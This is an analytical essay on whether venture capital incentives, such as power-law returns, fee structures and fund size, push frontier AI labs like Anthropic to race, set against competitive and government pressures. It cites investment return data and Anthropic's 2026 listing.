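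Founders' shares often carry ten votes each. If every other share carries one vote, a founder who owns 10% of the company has 100 of every 190 votes, or 53%. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of its votes through a single special share, as Wise reported in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, got even stronger terms for her startup, Thinking Machines Lab. Fortune (2025) reported that they in effect let her make board decisions alone. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, an investor for 25 years, had come across only one other deal like it, in the same month.

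Broughman and Wansley interpret investors' leniency towards founders as something investors offer in exchange for riskier plans. Goodwin gives a simpler explanation, that investors make concessions because they must outbid one another. But Goodwin also finds that founders negotiate fixed opportunities to sell some of their shares early, which is one of the rewards in Broughman and Wansley's bargain.

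A choice of investors also gives a founder less freedom than it seems to. If ten funds want a stake and all ten want rapid growth, the founder will get an investor who wants rapid growth whichever fund they pick. These terms are available only in what Goodwin calls a narrow slice of the market, and most startups still accept the usual investor protections.

### Investors with other aims

Many of the largest cheques come from strategic investors rather than venture funds. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, calculates that Amazon and Google have put roughly $51 billion into Anthropic, all for non-voting shares.

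Google accounts for about $33 billion of that. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, however much computing it uses. That is almost four times Google's investment, although Google has to pay to supply the computing. Unlike a venture fund, Google can earn money from the lab without selling its shares. Google also sells its own Gemini models to many of the same customers, so it doesn't necessarily gain when Anthropic moves faster.

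Sovereign wealth funds do not have to persuade pension funds to back their next fund, so the critics' arguments about fees and fundraising apply to them only when they invest through a venture firm.

Strategic investors have different aims from venture funds but may still push labs to move just as fast. A company that rents out computing wants labs to use more of it, which favours bigger models and more customers. Strategic investors also benefit when their stakes are marked up. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon's private holdings, chiefly its Anthropic shares, produced gains of $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, and that Alphabet has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its stake. All this weakens the argument that venture funds in particular hurry the labs, but it does much less to weaken the argument that investors in general do.

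### Racing because others race

Suppose two labs have equally good models ready, and three more months of testing would make either model safer. If both labs test, or both release at once, each earns $50 billion. If only one tests, it earns $30 billion and its rival earns $70 billion. Each lab is $20 billion better off skipping the tests, whatever the other does, even though both could test and reduce the danger without earning any less than if both skipped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI. The payoffs would be the same whether a foundation, a state or a venture fund owned the lab.

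In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes its passage about the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Two of those four labs relied on outside investors, while the other two belonged to highly profitable listed companies.

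In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, a statement quoted by Lawfare. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed the company to one step on its own, giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. He treated limits on speed as something companies would have to agree on together, with government support. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

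Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, attributes the danger of a race to the bottom to labs' incentive to beat competitors and gain market share. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so even an agreement that every lab wanted could run into legal trouble. Felstead adds that fear of antitrust law may discourage labs from cooperating on safety.

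Some scholars find that rivalry can make AI labs rush even without investors. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an economic model with no investors and, in its main scenario, attributes most of the labs' extra speed to the contest for commercial leadership. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another model, in which firms may keep racing even when they expect advanced AI to do more harm than good, because a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part.

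*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-person race in which human participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind led them to choose the unsafe option. The experiment shows that rivalry alone can make people less careful, but it can't show how much of a real lab's haste comes from rivalry.

Statements by lab leaders are weaker evidence than they seem. Blaming competitors excuses the speaker, and Amodei's essay appeared about six weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, when blaming investors would have been awkward. "Competitive pressure" may also include competition for funding.

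The example of the two labs also has a gap, because it assumes that the owner wants the extra $20 billion more than the tests. A foundation that valued the tests more highly would run them and accept the loss. The size of the prize also matters. When Gan halves the prize for leadership, the share of computing that racing labs devote to making models more capable falls from 50% to about 8%. Investors who make winning more valuable could therefore speed up a race they didn't start.

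### Governments and founders' beliefs

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a reason for speed unrelated to investors' returns. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

But the US government has not always pushed for speed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). In September six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast labs develop AI.

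Founders have their own reasons to hurry. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He also believes a leading company can draw its rivals towards safer practices, which gives a safety-minded founder a reason to stay in front, though he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even its safety standards inadequate.

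A founder with these beliefs would probably move quickly under any owner. But investors still help decide which founders run large labs. If they prefer people who think speed is a duty, the selection the critics describe could occur even when the founders are sincere.

### Comparing labs with different owners

If venture investors have little effect on how fast labs move, labs with little venture money should behave like labs with a lot of it, after accounting for size, country and place in the race. Useful measures would include the time between training a model and releasing it, and how often a lab delays a release after a bad test result. The critics expect labs that depend on venture money to be hastier.

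No one has published such a comparison, but safety grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, are a rough substitute. The institute had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators of safety practice, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The table lists each company's score, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and its main source of money. The institute did not group the companies by funding source.

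| Lab | Main source of money | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside investors | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Outside investors | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet | 2.01 |
| Meta | Its own profits | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Outside investors | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Its parent, Alibaba | 0.87 |
| xAI | Outside investors, then SpaceX | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | 0.47 |
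| Mistral | Outside investors | 0.33 |

The five labs that relied on outside investors average 1.36, and the other four average 1.17. The differences within each group are far larger than the difference between the two averages. Anthropic and Mistral, which have both raised venture money, rank first and last.

The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached agreed danger limits. Some of the new conditions depend on what competitors do. The labs made these changes despite having very different owners, as would be expected if rivalry drives their decisions.

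Both findings fit the view that venture investors matter little, but neither is strong evidence for it. The grades cover testing, transparency and governance, not speed. The five companies that answered the institute's survey also took the top five places, so the ranking may partly reflect willingness to answer questions. The "outside investors" category also mixes venture funds with cloud companies and sovereign funds.

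A larger problem is that the labs affect one another. Suppose Google would test a model for five months if it had no rivals, but cuts testing to three months to keep up with a venture-backed competitor that tests for only three. A comparison would find no difference between the two companies' testing periods, even though venture money had shortened both.

Labs without venture investors can still have other investors to satisfy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that listed companies must show shareholders progress every quarter, which leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. Google and a venture-backed lab might behave alike because both kinds of investor want the same thing. A founder-funded lab such as DeepSeek is a cleaner comparison, but it differs from the American labs in so many other ways that this one case is weak evidence.

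### Influence without votes

Critics reply that investors don't need votes to shape a lab. Founders with a majority of votes can win any dispute with their shareholders, but they can't make anyone buy new shares. Suppose a lab plans to raise $20 billion in March, and its staff want to delay a model from February to May for more tests. Even if no investor objects to the delay, the founders may release the model in February because they know buyers will look at the latest revenue. This would be an example of the informal influence that Gad Weiss describes.

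The critics' best example of power without votes is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The directors who dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders. According to TIME, Altman was back five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned. The episode shows that formal control can fail when a company depends on other people's money and work. It is weaker evidence of venture funds' influence, because Microsoft was the main investor and the staff had their own reasons to want Altman back.

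Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the separation between competitive pressure and investor pressure. He describes the labs as racing "to win market share and attract investor cash". On that account, a lab fears its rivals partly because they might take the money it hopes to raise in its next funding round, so it is a mistake to ask whether competition or capital sets the pace.

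Defenders of the rivalry argument can answer that a lab with eager investors can risk disappointing them, because if one fund dislikes a three-month delay, another will probably still buy the shares. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

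The two sides make different predictions about some labs. A lab with several years of cash and a close rival should hurry if rivalry sets the pace, but can take its time if the need for funding does. For a lab with a comfortable lead and only a few months of cash, the predictions are reversed. Such labs are hard to find because investors tend to give the most money to the labs in front.

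## How unequal venture returns are and what that does to an investor's choices

All three views assume that a few investments earn most of the profits in venture capital. Records of past investments support that assumption but leave some doubt about how extreme the pattern is. How extreme it is matters to a fund deciding how many companies to back and what sort of plan it wants their founders to follow.

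### How a power law works

Let X be the multiple of its cost that an investment returns, and let m be the smallest outcome counted. Under a power law, the chance that X exceeds any larger amount x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) sets how quickly large outcomes become rare. If m is 1, the formula covers only investments that at least return their cost. With α = 1.5, about 3.2% of these investments return more than ten times their cost and 0.1% return more than a hundred times. With α = 1.2, the figures are 6.3% and 0.4%.

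This is a Pareto distribution. If its exponent α is above 1, its average is mα/(α − 1), where m is the minimum value. The average is 3m when α = 1.5 and 6m when α = 1.2, so an analyst who misjudges α by 0.3 can be wrong about the average by a factor of two.

When α is below 2, the variance (the usual measure of spread) is infinite, and averages settle very slowly. Halving the typical error in an average takes four times as many observations for people's heights, eight times as many when α = 1.5, and 64 times as many when α = 1.2. An investor can therefore learn very little about a manager's skill from the manager's first 25 investments.

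When α is 1 or lower, the formula gives an infinite average return, which would imply that an investor should pay any price for any startup. The formula must stop applying at some size, because no company can be worth more than the whole economy. Below that limit, a portfolio's average return would still tend to rise as the investor added companies, because a larger portfolio is likely to include a winner that outweighs all the others.

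The formula also gives the share of the total that the biggest winners hold. Solving (m/x)^α = p for x shows that the top fraction p begins at a multiple of m × p^(−1/α). Investments above any threshold average α/(α − 1) times that threshold. Multiplying p by the average for the top group, and dividing by the average for everyone, leaves

share held by the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

Under a power law, the top 1% of investments produce 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%, of total returns when α = 1.5, and 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%, when α = 1.2. By comparison, the tallest 1% of people account for barely more than 1% of everyone's combined height.

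### What the return records show

Dixon's finding about the best funds is based on data from Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds. Correlation Ventures, a venture firm, compiled a larger set of outcomes. For Europe, the best source is *The European venture capital landscape* (Prencipe, 2017), which covers investments by funds backed by the European Investment Fund, an EU institution. *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) uses early-stage investments made through AngelList, an online platform for investing in startups.

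| Data | Sample | Lost money | Largest winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horsley Bridge | More than 7,000 investments, 1985–2014 | About half | 6% returned at least 10 times their cost and produced about 60% of all returns |
| Correlation Ventures | 21,640 financings, 2004–2013 | 65% | 4% returned at least 10 times their cost, and 0.4% at least 50 times |
| Prencipe, Europe | About 3,600 investments, 1996–2015 | 70% of exits | 4% of exits returned more than 5 times their cost and produced almost half of the proceeds |
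| Othman, AngelList | 1,808 investments, valued in June 2019 | Not stated | 1% of the profitable investments returned at least 22 times their cost |

Othman fits an exponent of 2.3, but the exponent in his version of the formula is larger by one, so his result corresponds to α = 1.3 here. At that value, the top 1% of profitable investments produce about 35% of the total returned by all profitable investments. The Horsley Bridge figures give roughly the same exponent if the investments were of similar size and the half that lost money returned almost nothing.

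A fund that depends entirely on its winners can still earn poor returns if those winners are too small or too few. The European exits returned an average of only 1.16 times their cost before fees, and the median exit returned 12 cents for each euro invested.

The European data also support the power law only in part. Prencipe found that the power law described multiples above 2.35, but other distributions fitted just as well. The usual alternative is the lognormal distribution, which arises when a company's value changes by many independent percentages in succession. Othman found that a lognormal curve closely matched the AngelList returns up to about ten times cost. Above that, the curve fell too fast, making the platform's best result, more than 100 times cost, virtually impossible.

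They disagree only about the rarest outcomes. Under a power law with α = 1.5, each tenfold increase in the multiple makes an outcome about 32 times rarer. Under a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the natural logarithm of the multiple, returns above 100 are 58 times rarer than returns above 10, and returns above 1,000 are about 500 times rarer again. An investor who expects the lognormal pattern would be much less willing to pay for a tiny chance of an enormous success. A sample of 3,600 investments contains only three or four one-in-a-thousand outcomes, too few to show which investor is right.

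Missing failures cause a different problem by making average returns look too high. A startup usually gets a new price when it raises money, sells itself or lists its shares, and successful companies do these things more often. Suppose ten companies each cost $1 million. Three raise new money at four times the old price, while the other seven raise nothing and are worth $300,000 each. Averaging only the new prices gives a multiple of 4, but the ten companies together are worth 1.41 times what they cost.

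John Cochrane's *The Risk and Return of Venture Capital* (2005) estimated the size of this error using US financing rounds from 1987 to June 2000. Accounting for the companies without new prices cut the average yearly return from 698% to 59%. Even the lower figure depends heavily on a few extreme gains, and the data end only months after the peak of the dot-com boom.

Othman's sample has this weakness because it leaves out companies whose valuation had not changed. Many of the gains it includes were also still on paper. Prencipe's data are more reliable on this point because the European fund's managers had to report every investment, including failures. Omitting failures distorts the average much more than the exponent, since it doesn't change the size of one winner relative to another. There is therefore strong evidence that a few investments dominate returns, but much weaker evidence on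 how much the average investment earns.

### What a fund does with these odds

Suppose a company can follow one of two plans, each of which returns nothing if it fails. The steady plan has a 90% chance of returning twice the investors' money, so its average multiple is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The ambitious plan has a 5% chance of returning 60 times the money, so its average multiple is 0.05 × 60 = 3.

A fund that divides its money equally among 25 companies with ambitious plans has a 28% chance that all of them fail. A single success returns 60/25 = 2.4 times the whole fund, which beats the steady plan's average. A pension fund that backs ten such funds, 250 companies in all, has about a 94% chance of making more than 1.8 times its money and less than a 1% chance of losing any, so it has good reason to want every manager to choose the ambitious plan. A manager with a single fund faces more risk, but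 carried interest works like an option on the fund's profit and makes the gamble more attractive.

These odds hold only if the companies succeed or fail independently, and AI companies may not. Many need the same chips and the enthusiasm of the same investors. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a slump in which every ambitious plan fails, and that otherwise each has a 10% chance of success. Each company still has a 5% chance overall. But the chance that all 25 fail rises from 28% to 54%, and the pension fund with 250 companies would lose everything about half the time.

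The same example shows why early investors care more about large successes than about avoiding failure. Raising the chance of a 60-fold return from 5% to 6% adds 0.6 to the average multiple, while recovering all the money invested in half the failures adds only 0.475. An investor who looks only at the average return would therefore want to drop a precaution that lowers the chance of a huge success by even one percentage point, unless the precaution saved a great deal of money elsewhere. This supports the critics' account of what investors want, but not their claim that investors get it.

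How many companies to back depends on how well the investor can choose. A fund that picks at random gets the same average return from ten companies as from 25, but its results vary more with ten. If studying ten companies closely raises each one's chance of success from 5% to 8%, the average multiple rises from 3 to 4.8, but the chance that every company fails rises from 28% with 25 companies to 43% with ten.

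Thiel trusts the investor's judgement and recommends holding only seven or eight promising companies. Othman thinks the mathematics supports investing broadly instead. He drew thousands of random ten-company portfolios from the AngelList data and compared them with one that invested equally in every company in the data. After fees, the broad portfolio beat 74% of the small ones, mainly because most small portfolios missed the few enormous winners. In practice, nobody can buy a share of every startup, and the founders of the most sought-after companies choose their investors. His simulation also picked companies at random, so it can't show that Thiel's approach fails for managers who are skilled at choosing.

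An investor can compromise between many small investments and a few large ones by reserving money for later rounds. Suppose that after two years, five of the 25 ambitious companies have reached a milestone. Each of those five now has a one-in-four chance of the 60-fold outcome, and the other twenty have no chance. If the price of the five has tripled, a new investment in them can return at most 20 times its cost, but its average multiple is 0.25 × 20 = 5, compared with 3 for the first cheques.

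The advantage of holding a reserve disappears if the price has risen fivefold, because the average return on new money is then 0.25 × 12 = 3. If the price has risen further, the fund would have done better to invest everything at the start. A reserve therefore raises returns only when the fund learns something that the new price does not fully reflect.

### Why a founder should weigh the odds differently

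A founder with only one company can't rely on these averages. Economists often represent a cautious person by assuming that wealth of w is worth −1/w to them, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Such a person would be indifferent to a coin toss that either doubled their wealth or cut it by a third.

Suppose this founder has savings of $1 million and shares worth $2 million, and must choose between the two plans. The steady plan offers a 90% chance that the shares will be worth $4 million, and the ambitious plan offers a 5% chance that they will be worth $120 million. The ambitious plan pays more on average, $6 million against $3.6 million. But the founder would value the steady plan the same as a guaranteed $2.57 million and the ambitious plan the same as a guaranteed $52,000. Even if the prize were unlimited, a 5% chance of it would be worth less than $53,000 to this founder,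 because the shares would still be worth nothing 95% of the time.

Robert Hall and Susan Woodward (2010) applied this kind of reasoning to US venture-backed companies in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*. Almost three quarters of the founders received nothing at exit, although the average payoff was $5.8 million. Using the same assumption about caution, Hall and Woodward calculated that someone with less than $700,000 in savings would be better off in a salaried job.

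Real founders often accept these odds anyway. Some are overconfident, and others care more about what they are building than about the money. A founder who fails may also find a good job or raise money again, which would leave them better off than the failed founder in the example. Broughman and Wansley argue that selling some shares early has a similar effect.

*Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders sold about $280 million of shares in the November listing and kept about $20 billion worth. Each sold only about 1.4% of their holding. Because almost all their wealth is still in Anthropic, the formula would still treat them as badly exposed to one company. That seems doubtful for people who have $280 million in hand and have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, although the pledges are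 not legally binding.

### The gains from Anthropic's listing

Most venture firms passed on Anthropic in its first two years, when it relied largely on wealthy individuals and cloud companies for funding. Spark Capital led a $450 million round in May 2023 and gained board representation, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. By the time Anthropic listed its shares, its main venture backers together held stakes worth more than $100 billion.

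The table uses estimates by the technology news site The Information, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026). They are based on a company value of $1.4 trillion, slightly below the value at the final offering price. Spark's percentage and Coatue's multiple are calculated from the other figures.

| Firm | Money invested | Share of Anthropic | Estimated value | Multiple of cost |
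|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | About $1 billion | Almost 1.5% | $21 billion | 21 |
| Spark Capital | $777 million | About 1% | $14 billion | 18 |
| Sound Ventures | $435 million | 0.5% | $7 billion | 16 |
| Lightspeed Venture Partners | Over $3 billion | 1.8% | Over $25 billion | 8 |
| Bessemer Venture Partners | Over $840 million | 0.5% | About $7 billion | 8 |
| Iconiq | Over $6 billion | Almost 2% | $28 billion | 4.5 |
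| Coatue Management | $4.75 billion | 0.75% | $10.5 billion | 2.2 |

Other reports give different amounts. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) puts Menlo's holding at about $25 billion and Bessemer's at about $10 billion at the $83 offering price, which would raise their multiples to roughly 25 and 12. The higher share price explains only part of the gap. Shares that some firms hold through special vehicles may account for some of the rest. *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert* (Seyfferth, 2026) puts Lightspeed's stake at slightly more than 2% of the company, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at less than 2%.

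The early backers used reserves for follow-on investments. Spark's first cheque was $75 million and Sound's was $35 million, and both firms invested more than 90% of their money later, at higher prices. Their multiples of 18 and 16 combine very profitable first investments with less profitable later ones. Iconiq's multiple is a quarter of Spark's, but its estimated gain is $22 billion, compared with Spark's $13 billion.

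Menlo had to set aside its usual rules to invest in Anthropic. Its partner Matt Murphy said in a podcast, summarised in 虎嗅网's *Anthropic早期投资人马特·墨菲复盘零收入阶段投资，称多数大模型实验室难有好结局* (2026), that Anthropic had no revenue when the firm first bought shares, at a valuation of more than $4 billion, and that the investment did not properly suit any of Menlo's funds. To lead a later round, Menlo raised a special fund of more than $500 million from investors who could not see Anthropic's financial forecasts and were betting on one company rather than a diversified portfolio.

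Notable Capital, which mostly backs young companies, bought in even later, when Anthropic was already worth $61.5 billion, a price that many of Notable's limited partners found hard to understand. It invested about 10% of the US portion of a fund of more than $1 billion, and that stake is now worth roughly 15 times its cost, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026). If every other investment in that portion went to zero, this one would still return about one and a half times the whole portion.

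### Gains that investors have not yet collected

Nearly all of this wealth is still on paper. The public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic. The other $1.9 billion or so is close to what the seven founders received in total for their shares, so venture funds can have sold little, if anything. Before the offering, Bessemer and Menlo were among the existing investors who planned to buy more, according to 金融界.

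MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes that insiders still have billions of shares in lock-up and argues that later sales could push the price down over the next year. Dina reports that Murphy said after the listing that a venture firm's job was "to get dollars back into foundations and endowments" and that Menlo had delivered more than $1 billion in returns to each of more than five of its investors. But the podcast summary from October valued similar gains for three Menlo backers at the price of Anthropic's latest private round, so these returns may also be largely unrealised.

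The first two days of trading showed how much paper gains can change. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They closed at $88.91 the next day. If Menlo held $25 billion of stock at the offering price, it lost about $2.5 billion on the second day, more than twice what it had paid for the stake. The finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out that SpaceX shares had traded between $104.83 and $225.64 since June (John, 2026, *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*).

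An investor with a holding this valuable faces different odds from one making a first investment. Another 60-fold gain would make Anthropic worth $90 trillion, about three times the yearly output of the United States, so the ambitious plan in the earlier example is no longer available. A scandal that halved the share price would cost Menlo about $12 billion. The power law gives investors a strong reason to favour ambitious plans in a young company, but a much weaker one once the company is very large. They could still want the company to move fast for other reasons, such as protecting its lead.

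### Why Anthropic says little about the average AI investment

Investors and journalists study Anthropic's backers because the company succeeded. Few people would now be calculating Bessemer's multiple if it had lost money on Anthropic. Dina reports that in April 2024 Bessemer's own team warned in a memo that the firm could lose some or all of its investment if Anthropic missed its targets.

Murphy expects most of the more than 70 newer AI labs to end badly, even though some have raised $1 billion in their first major round, but he also expects some spectacular acquisitions. Suppose an investor had put $100 million into each of 71 labs, and one of them returned 21 times its cost, as Menlo's stake has on paper. The winner would bring in $2.1 billion against a total cost of $7.1 billion. The other 70 would have to return an average of 71 cents on the dollar for the investor to break even. In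 the Correlation Ventures data, 65% of financings returned less than they cost.

Anthropic's main venture backers hold about $100 billion of its shares, equal to about a quarter of the $395 billion that went into US AI deals from 2023 to 2025. The comparison is rough because cloud companies and sovereign funds supplied much of that money and have large gains of their own. The average return on AI investing will depend mostly on companies whose shares are not yet publicly traded.

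## Whether fees reward raising larger funds and writing larger cheques

A venture manager collects fees whether or not the average AI investment makes money. Critics say these fees give managers an incentive to raise more money than they can invest well, and that a bigger fund then needs bigger cheques and bigger companies.

### What a manager earns from size

Two hypothetical funds each charge the usual 2% a year for ten years and 20% of the profit. One raises $500 million and triples it, while the other raises $5 billion and returns only 1.5 times that amount.

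| | $500 million fund | $5 billion fund |
|---|---|---|
| Total proceeds | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Fees over ten years | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Carried interest | $200 million | $500 million |
| Manager's total | $300 million | $1.5 billion |
| Investors receive, per dollar paid in | $2.60 | $1.40 |

The larger fund's manager earns five times as much despite a much worse result. The smaller fund's manager would have to return ten times the investors' money to match the $1 billion that the larger fund pays in fees alone.

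The table is simplified. Fees reduce the money available for shares, so the smaller fund has only $400 million to invest and must return 3.75 times that amount to triple the total. Many funds also charge the fee on commitments only while they are making new investments, and then on the cost of the investments they still hold. If the larger fund switches after five years and then holds an average of $2 billion at cost, its total fees fall to $700 million.

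Very large funds may also charge a lower rate. IB Interview Questions' *Private equity fund structure*, a guide for finance job seekers, gives a rate of 1.25% to 1.5% for the biggest buyout funds, which buy control of established companies. At 1.25% for ten years, the manager of the $5 billion fund would still earn more than $1.1 billion in total. But a large firm has more partners and staff to pay, so each partner gains less than these totals suggest.

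Fees can tempt a manager to accept more money than planned. Suppose the manager of the $500 million fund takes another $500 million and loses all of it, while the original $500 million still brings in $1.5 billion. Fees double to $200 million and carried interest halves to $100 million, so the manager still earns $300 million. The investors' return drops from $2.60 to $1.40 per dollar. If the extra money came back without a profit, the manager would earn $400 million.

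Metrick and Yasuda (2010), in *The Economics of Private Equity Funds*, modelled what managers could expect to earn under the contracts of 238 venture and buyout funds raised between 1993 and 2006. About two thirds of the expected revenue did not depend on performance. That is plausible given the terms above, under which the fees' share of the manager's pay is one divided by the fund's multiple. If a fund returns 1.5 times its money, fees make up two thirds of the manager's pay.

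Metrick and Yasuda also found that experienced buyout managers increased the size of their funds faster than venture managers did, and earned more per partner as a result. They concluded that the venture capital business was harder to scale than the buyout business. Their data end well before the largest venture firms began raising several billion dollars at a time.

### Carried interest as an option

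Carried interest gives the manager a share of any profit but no share of a loss. It resembles a stock option, which pays its holder if the stock's price rises and costs nothing more if the price falls.

Suppose a fund puts $100 million into a single company, leaving fees aside. A steady plan has a 90% chance of doubling the money, and an ambitious one has a 5% chance of returning 30 times the money. Either returns nothing if it fails. The steady plan returns 1.8 times the money on average and the ambitious one 1.5 times. The manager's expected carried interest is

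steady: 0.9 × 20% × $100 million = $18 million

ambitious: 0.05 × 20% × $2.9 billion = $29 million

The manager therefore expects $11 million more from the ambitious plan than from the steady one, even though the ambitious plan is worth $30 million less overall. The limited partners can expect $121 million from the ambitious plan, compared with $162 million from the steady one.

A portfolio weakens this effect because failures reduce the profit from successes. If the fund divides its $100 million equally among 25 such companies, the expected carried interest is $16 million with steady plans and about $15.5 million with ambitious ones, so the manager no longer gains from the worse bet. But this calculation assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently. If they share the risk of a slump described earlier, the expected carried interest from ambitious plans rises to almost $21 million,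 although each plan's overall chance of success is still 5%. A fund full of AI companies that depend on the same boom could therefore give its manager an incentive to choose the worse bet, despite holding many companies.

Managers also put some of their own money at risk, but their contribution, commonly 1% of the fund, is usually too small to matter here. In the one-company example, a manager who cared only about average earnings would have to contribute about 27% before the two plans looked equally good.

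Reputation probably restrains managers more. The ambitious plan fails 95% of the time and the steady one 10%. If a failure prevents the manager from raising another $100 million fund, which would pay $20 million in fees, the extra risk of failure costs the manager an average of 0.85 × $20 million = $17 million, more than the $11 million gain from choosing the ambitious plan. Reputation restrains managers less if a thirtyfold success would let them raise a far bigger fund next time.

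### What a large fund needs from its companies

If a $5 billion fund owns 10% of a company at exit, the company must be worth $50 billion for that stake to return the fund once. Even a 10% stake can be hard to keep, because companies sell new shares as they grow. tremendous.blog's *Why a 20 billion fund can't work* (2025) assumes that this dilution will cut an early investor's 20% stake by about half before the exit.

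Exits of this size are rare. *$1B Funds Require Outcomes That Are Rarer Than You Think*, from Founder Collective, a venture firm that keeps its own funds small, covers roughly 100,000 venture-backed companies founded since 2000. About 450 passed $1 billion in value, fewer than 100 passed $10 billion and about a dozen passed $100 billion. A $100 million fund that holds 10% of any one of the 450 can earn back the whole fund from that stake.

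Josh Kopelman, co-founder of the early-stage firm First Round Capital, made a much-discussed version of this calculation in 2025. His "venture arrogance score" is the share of all the value created by startups that a fund would have to capture to meet its target. In the example given in *Lessons from Josh Kopelman*, a $7 billion fund owns 10% of its companies at exit and aims to return 2.5 times its money. It needs companies worth

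$7 billion × 2.5 ÷ 0.10 = $175 billion

Spread over a three-year investing period, that is $58 billion a year, or about 30% of the value Kopelman assumed US startups create annually. Other accounts give a higher return target, which would raise the score. Sourcery's *Jack Altman Hits 100x Growth w/ Uncapped* gives three times the money invested, and Torstensson's *Interview with Josh Kopelman (First Round Capital)* (2025) gives four times.

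The score depends heavily on which year is treated as normal. $58 billion was 7% of the value of all US venture exits in 2021, half in 2023 and a fifth in 2025, based on figures in *Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026). It is tiny next to the 2026 total. Fortune's *The SpaceX IPO marks a lopsided win for venture* (2026) valued the year's listings at $1.8 trillion by June, though a fund could share in most of that value only if it owned SpaceX.

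Funds that invest late can also manage with stakes of much less than 10%. SaaStr's *What VCs are looking for now* points out that $100 million invested at a $5 billion valuation buys 2% of a company, and makes five times its cost if the company reaches $25 billion. The size of the stake doesn't affect that multiple. Iconiq's large paper gain on less than 2% of Anthropic is an example. But such a fund needs companies that can absorb very large cheques and still grow several times over, and the leading AI labs are among the few that can.

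Fund size also affects which outcomes an investor will welcome. Suppose a buyer offers $500 million for a company in which the founder owns 20% and a fund owns 10%. The founder would receive $100 million and the fund $50 million, which is half the size of a $100 million fund but only 1% of a $5 billion one. Kopelman warns founders about this mismatch, which gives a large fund a reason to prefer continued expansion to a safe sale, even if its manager never thinks about fees.

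### The largest funds of 2025 and 2026

Andreessen Horowitz raised $15 billion across six or seven funds in January 2026. Walker (2026) notes in *A16z Raised 15 Billion as VC Concentrates at the Top* that all US venture firms together raised $45 billion in 2015. In August the firm enlarged its latest growth fund, which invests in more established startups, from $6.75 billion to $8.5 billion, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Expanded Its Fifth Growth Fund to $8.5 Billion* (2026). A few days earlier, it had announced another $1.1 billion for chips, data centres and other AI hardware, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*.

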